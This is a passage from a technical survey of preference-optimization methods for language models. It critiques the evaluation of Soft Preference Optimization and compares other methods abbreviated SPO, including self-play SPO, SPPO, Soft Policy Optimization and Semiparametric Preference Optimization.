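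Selection further weakens these comparisons. In the story experiments, the authors measured each method's win rate repeatedly during training and reported the peak. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of settings tried. In the 2024 revision, the authors tried seven values of β for every method and five values of α for SPO, which allows up to 35 combinations for SPO against 7 for DPO. For the ranked and best-of-n data, they tried DPO only at β = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Only the last is within the range practitioners usually choose, so the baseline may have had too little regularization. Using separate test prompts for the final comparison and trying a wider range of settings for DPO would have removed much of this doubt.

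The methods differed most after the peak. In the April 2024 version, DPO's win rate later fell below 50%, so the judge preferred the starting model. In the revision, DPO and IPO both fell below 30%, while SPO hovered around 50%. This fits the prediction that an online penalty limits the damage from overtraining, and it agrees with what Song and colleagues found after five passes. But 40,000 steps of 128 pairs amount to about 50 passes over the dataset, far more than a normal DPO run. SPO's 50% win rate also means it had lost its whole gain over the starting model. Anyone who stops training near the peak would see little of SPO's advantage.

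The most direct evidence on where to regularize is an ablation in the October 2024 version. SPO with its own regularizer had a win rate of 60.8%, and three alternatives had 59.9%, 59.7% and 54.1%. The weakest alternative did clearly worse, but a lead of about one point over the other two is too small to show that the global penalty is better. The accompanying text also still had "xx%" in place of some numbers.

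All of these results come from the paper that introduced SPO, and all the judges were GPT models. In the story experiments, the judge was the same model that had labeled the training data. This keeps the target consistent, but it measures how well a method learns one model's preferences, and human readers might rank the stories differently. None of the experiments measured how varied the trained models' answers were, although control over variety is the main advantage claimed for α. Win rates don't measure variety, since a model that wrote the same excellent story every time could score very well.

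## Other methods abbreviated SPO

At least 14 other methods share the initials SPO. Those with "preference" in their names mostly learn from comparisons, while those with "policy" learn from numerical rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The oldest of these methods comes from operations research. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) trained forecasts according to the quality of the decisions based on them. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced two closely related self-play methods, and *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modified the second. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) relaxed the Bradley-Terry model.

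Other preference methods abbreviated SPO appear in *SPO* (2024), *Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (2024), *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning* (2025). *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) and *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) each present a method called Stable Preference Optimization.

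In reinforcement learning, SPO also stands for *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. SPO can also mean *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), which changes the prompt instead of training a model.

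| Full name | Year | What it learns from | What it optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft Preference Optimization* | 2024 | Compared answers, plus the model's own unlabeled samples | A preference loss with exponent α, plus a KL penalty |
| Self-Play Preference Optimization, by Swamy and colleagues | 2024 | Comparisons between the policy's own attempts | Win rate against its recent attempts |
| SPPO, by Wu and colleagues (variant of self-play) | 2024 | Prompts and a preference model | A squared loss on estimated win rates |
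| S-SPPO, by Chen and colleagues (variant of SPPO) | 2026 | The same, plus a measure of similarity between answers | The SPPO loss with weaker targets for similar answers, plus a term that keeps their representations apart |
| Semiparametric Preference Optimization, by Kallus | 2025 | Compared answers | Reward within a KL budget, without an assumed logistic link |
| Sequential Preference Optimization, in *SPO* | 2024 | Comparisons on several dimensions | One dimension at a time, while preserving earlier ones |
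| Self-supervised Preference Optimization | 2024 | Compared answers, plus versions with key content removed | A loss such as DPO's, plus one for classifying degrees of preference |
| Stable Preference Optimization (July) | 2025 | Compared answers | DPO recast as two nested optimization problems |
| Stable Preference Optimization (August), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* | 2025 | Compared answers | A finite target for the gap between two answers |
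| Step-by-step Preference Optimization | 2024 | Partly generated images, ranked by a preference model | A revised DPO loss at each step of image generation |
| Structured Preference Optimization | 2025 | Reasoning chains scored for coherence and attention to the image | Better-scored chains in visual task planning |
| Soft Policy Optimization, by Cohen and colleagues | 2025 | Pass/fail rewards on new or old answers | Reward minus a KL penalty |
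| Simple Policy Optimization, by Xie and colleagues | 2024 | Rewards | PPO's objective with a penalty in place of clipping |
| Segment Policy Optimization | 2025 | Rewards | Reward, with credit assigned to segments of an answer |
| Single-stream Policy Optimization | 2025 | Rewards, one answer per prompt | Reward relative to a running estimate |
| SPO++, by Ruan and colleagues (variant of single-stream) | 2026 | Rewards from tool-using agents | The same, with a different normalization |
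| Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization | 2025 | A language model's comparisons of outputs | The wording of a prompt |
| Smart "Predict, then Optimize", by Elmachtoub and Grigas | 2017 | Data for predicting the inputs to a decision problem | The quality of the resulting decisions |

### Self-play and the minimax winner

RLHF, DPO and Soft Preference Optimization all fit preferences with a reward, and no reward can reproduce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Swamy and colleagues instead treat learning as a game in which two policies each produce an attempt and a rater picks the better one. A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. One always exists, even when preferences are cyclic, as long as policies can choose at random.

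The usual way to find such a policy is to train two models against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule would stay identical anyway. Their practical version repeats four steps:

1. Sample an attempt from the current policy.
2. Have a rater or preference model compare it with each attempt in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.
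3. Use the average result as the attempt's reward, divided equally among its steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and replace the oldest attempt in the queue.

The experiments with self-play SPO used simulated control tasks, not language models. With three options and cyclic preferences, the method found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a version with a reward model typically settled on a single option. When a true reward determined the preferences, self-play matched or beat the reward-model version. It did noticeably worse on some tasks when labels were flipped at random, because it had no learned model to average out the noise. Applying the method to a language model would also take more computation, because attempts at one prompt can't be compared with attempts at another, so each prompt needs several samples.

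### An example with cyclic preferences

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. The dataset contains all three pairs equally often.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Optimization's preference loss, α = 1 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Minimax winner | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The preference loss ranks the answers by their average results. A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%. No value of α puts C ahead of A. Raters prefer C to A, but the fitted policy prefers A to C about 60% of the time because A's large advantage over B raises A's reward.

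The minimax winner weights each answer in proportion to how far the contest between the other two is from an even split. A's win rate against B is 40 points above even, and the other two contests are 10 points from even, so the weights are 40 for C and 10 each for A and B. Every answer wins exactly half the time against this mixture. For example, A wins 50% against itself, 90% against B and 40% against C, which averages 50% with these weights.

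A policy that always answers A beats the first policy in the table 55% of the time, but it can only tie with the minimax winner. The first policy does better against an opponent that picks evenly among the three answers, winning 53% of the time compared with 50% for the minimax winner. The minimax winner is safer against an unknown opponent, but it gives up some wins against a weak one.

The minimax winner also does not preserve disagreement in general. With only two answers and raters split 73 to 27, Soft Preference Optimization's loss at α = 1 gives 73% and 27%, while the minimax winner always gives the majority's answer, even if the split is 51 to 49. Swamy and colleagues criticize reward models because a tiny error can make the policy always choose one of two equally popular options, but an exact minimax winner is just as sensitive in this case.

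### SPPO

Wu and colleagues independently developed a self-play method for language models with the same full name, and abbreviated it SPPO to distinguish it from SPO. (The same four letters also refer to Sequence-Level PPO, a method for long reasoning tasks, in *SPPO* (2026).)

Each round of training starts from the current model, π_t, which writes five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a small preference model, compares them, and the average result estimates how often each answer y would beat a fresh answer from π_t. Wu and colleagues keep the best and worst answers and train the next model to minimize the average of

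( log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η · ( P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2 ) )².

In SPPO, an answer that wins half the time should keep its current probability, and one that wins more often should become more likely, with the parameter η setting the size of the change. The exact update would multiply each probability by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x)) and rescale, which requires a sum over all possible answers, like the Z(x) that DPO cancels. SPPO approximates the logarithm of this sum as η/2, which gives every answer its own target. The loss therefore pushes the preferred answer's probability up, whereas DPO's loss constrains only the gap between the two answers.

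Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches a minimax winner, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T if η also shrinks like 1/√T. Their experiments used three rounds, kept the final model instead of the average and set η to 1,000. At that value, an answer with an 80% win rate should become e^300 times as likely, which a short run won't come close to achieving. The results therefore test the loss more than the theory of minimax winners.

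On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 17.1% to 28.5%. Repeated DPO training by Wu and colleagues peaked at 24.2%, and an existing model trained with three rounds of DPO scored 26.4%. SPPO's 2.1-point lead over the existing model is small for a test with 805 prompts. The gain also may not come from handling cycles, since SPPO changes the loss as well.

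Chen and colleagues found that PairRM often gives a large advantage to one of two answers with nearly the same meaning, and SPPO then trains on that noise. Their variant moves the target towards 50% as the answers become more similar. The variant reached 47.5% on the same test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with the 38.8% that Wu and colleagues reported for SPPO.

### Soft Policy Optimization and other reinforcement learning

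Soft Policy Optimization has the name most easily confused with Soft Preference Optimization, but it needs no preference comparisons. Cohen and colleagues use it to train a model on programming problems, with a reward of 0 if a solution passes all tests and −1 otherwise. The method uses the same objective as RLHF's second stage, so its optimum has the same form.

Here the optimal policy still produces different correct solutions when β is small, because they all have the same reward. If the reference model writes one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10% and failing programs 60%, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the two solutions 75% and 25%, and failing programs almost 0%. "Soft" refers to keeping this variety, whereas in Soft Preference Optimization it means that probabilities reflect how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

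The training method also needs a value for Z(x), which Cohen and colleagues estimate before training from 800 reference-model samples per prompt. They can then train each answer's log-ratio towards a value set by its reward, whether the current model, an older model or a person wrote the answer. PPO, by contrast, needs recent samples from the model itself and usually a second network to predict rewards. In their code-contest experiments, Soft Policy Optimization was more likely than PPO to succeed at least once in ten attempts, and it ran about 85% faster.

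Simple Policy Optimization is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and the gradient disappears once the ratio leaves the allowed range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Simple Policy Optimization replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty that pulls the ratio back.

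Single-stream Policy Optimization, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits to Xu and Ding, is an alternative to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. This provides no training signal when all the rewards are equal, and GRPO must wait for the slowest answer. The single-stream method samples one answer and compares its reward with a running estimate for that prompt.

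### Semiparametric Preference Optimization

Kallus keeps the reward but drops the assumption that a logistic function links it to preferences. Under one of the link functions in his experiments, raters prefer the better answer 51% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5, and 94% when it is 2. A logistic curve that gives 94% at a gap of 2 would give 67% at 0.5, so a method that assumes this curve misjudges many of the gaps.

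Kallus's methods replace the logistic function with an unknown increasing one. The data then no longer determine the scale of the rewards, so the user sets a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model instead of choosing β. Soft Preference Optimization's target, softmax(r), depends on that scale, because doubling every reward makes it sharper. Since Kallus's methods still give each answer a single reward, they don't allow cycles in preferences either.

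He develops three versions. The first fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy, the second estimates the link by regression, and the third avoids the link by ranking comparisons against each other. The practical form of the third is close to DPO. If s_i is β times the gap between the two log-ratios for comparison i, DPO minimizes log(1 + exp(−s_i)), while this version minimizes log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)) over pairs of comparisons.

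In simulations with ten possible actions, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link became less logistic, and the regression version did best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a similar pattern, except that the ranking version was the most stable. That experiment used a reward model in place of raters, and Kallus recommends reading the result only qualitatively.

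### Soft labels

In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), "soft" describes the data, whose labels record how strongly raters favor an answer, for example 70%, instead of only naming a winner. The paper's version of DPO multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by 2p − 1, where p is the label. This factor is 1 for a unanimous label, 0.4 for 70% and 0 for an even split, so pairs with nearly even labels have less influence on training.

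This doesn't make the final policy soft, because for any label above 50% the optimum still gives the rejected answer no probability, as DPO's does for a pair with a single label. The paper contrasts this with conservative DPO, which averages the losses for the two possible labels with weights p and 1 − p, so it stops at a gap that matches the label. In a test with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO reproduced the training data accurately but gave its highest probability to a low-reward action that was common in the data. The paper counts this as a failure because a model that always picks its most likely output would choose that action.

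Soft Preference Optimization could use graded labels in the conservative way, by averaging its preference loss over the two possible orderings of a pair. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the averaged loss has a finite optimum even for a pair that appears only once, and at α = 1 the policy's odds between the two answers would be 70 to 30.
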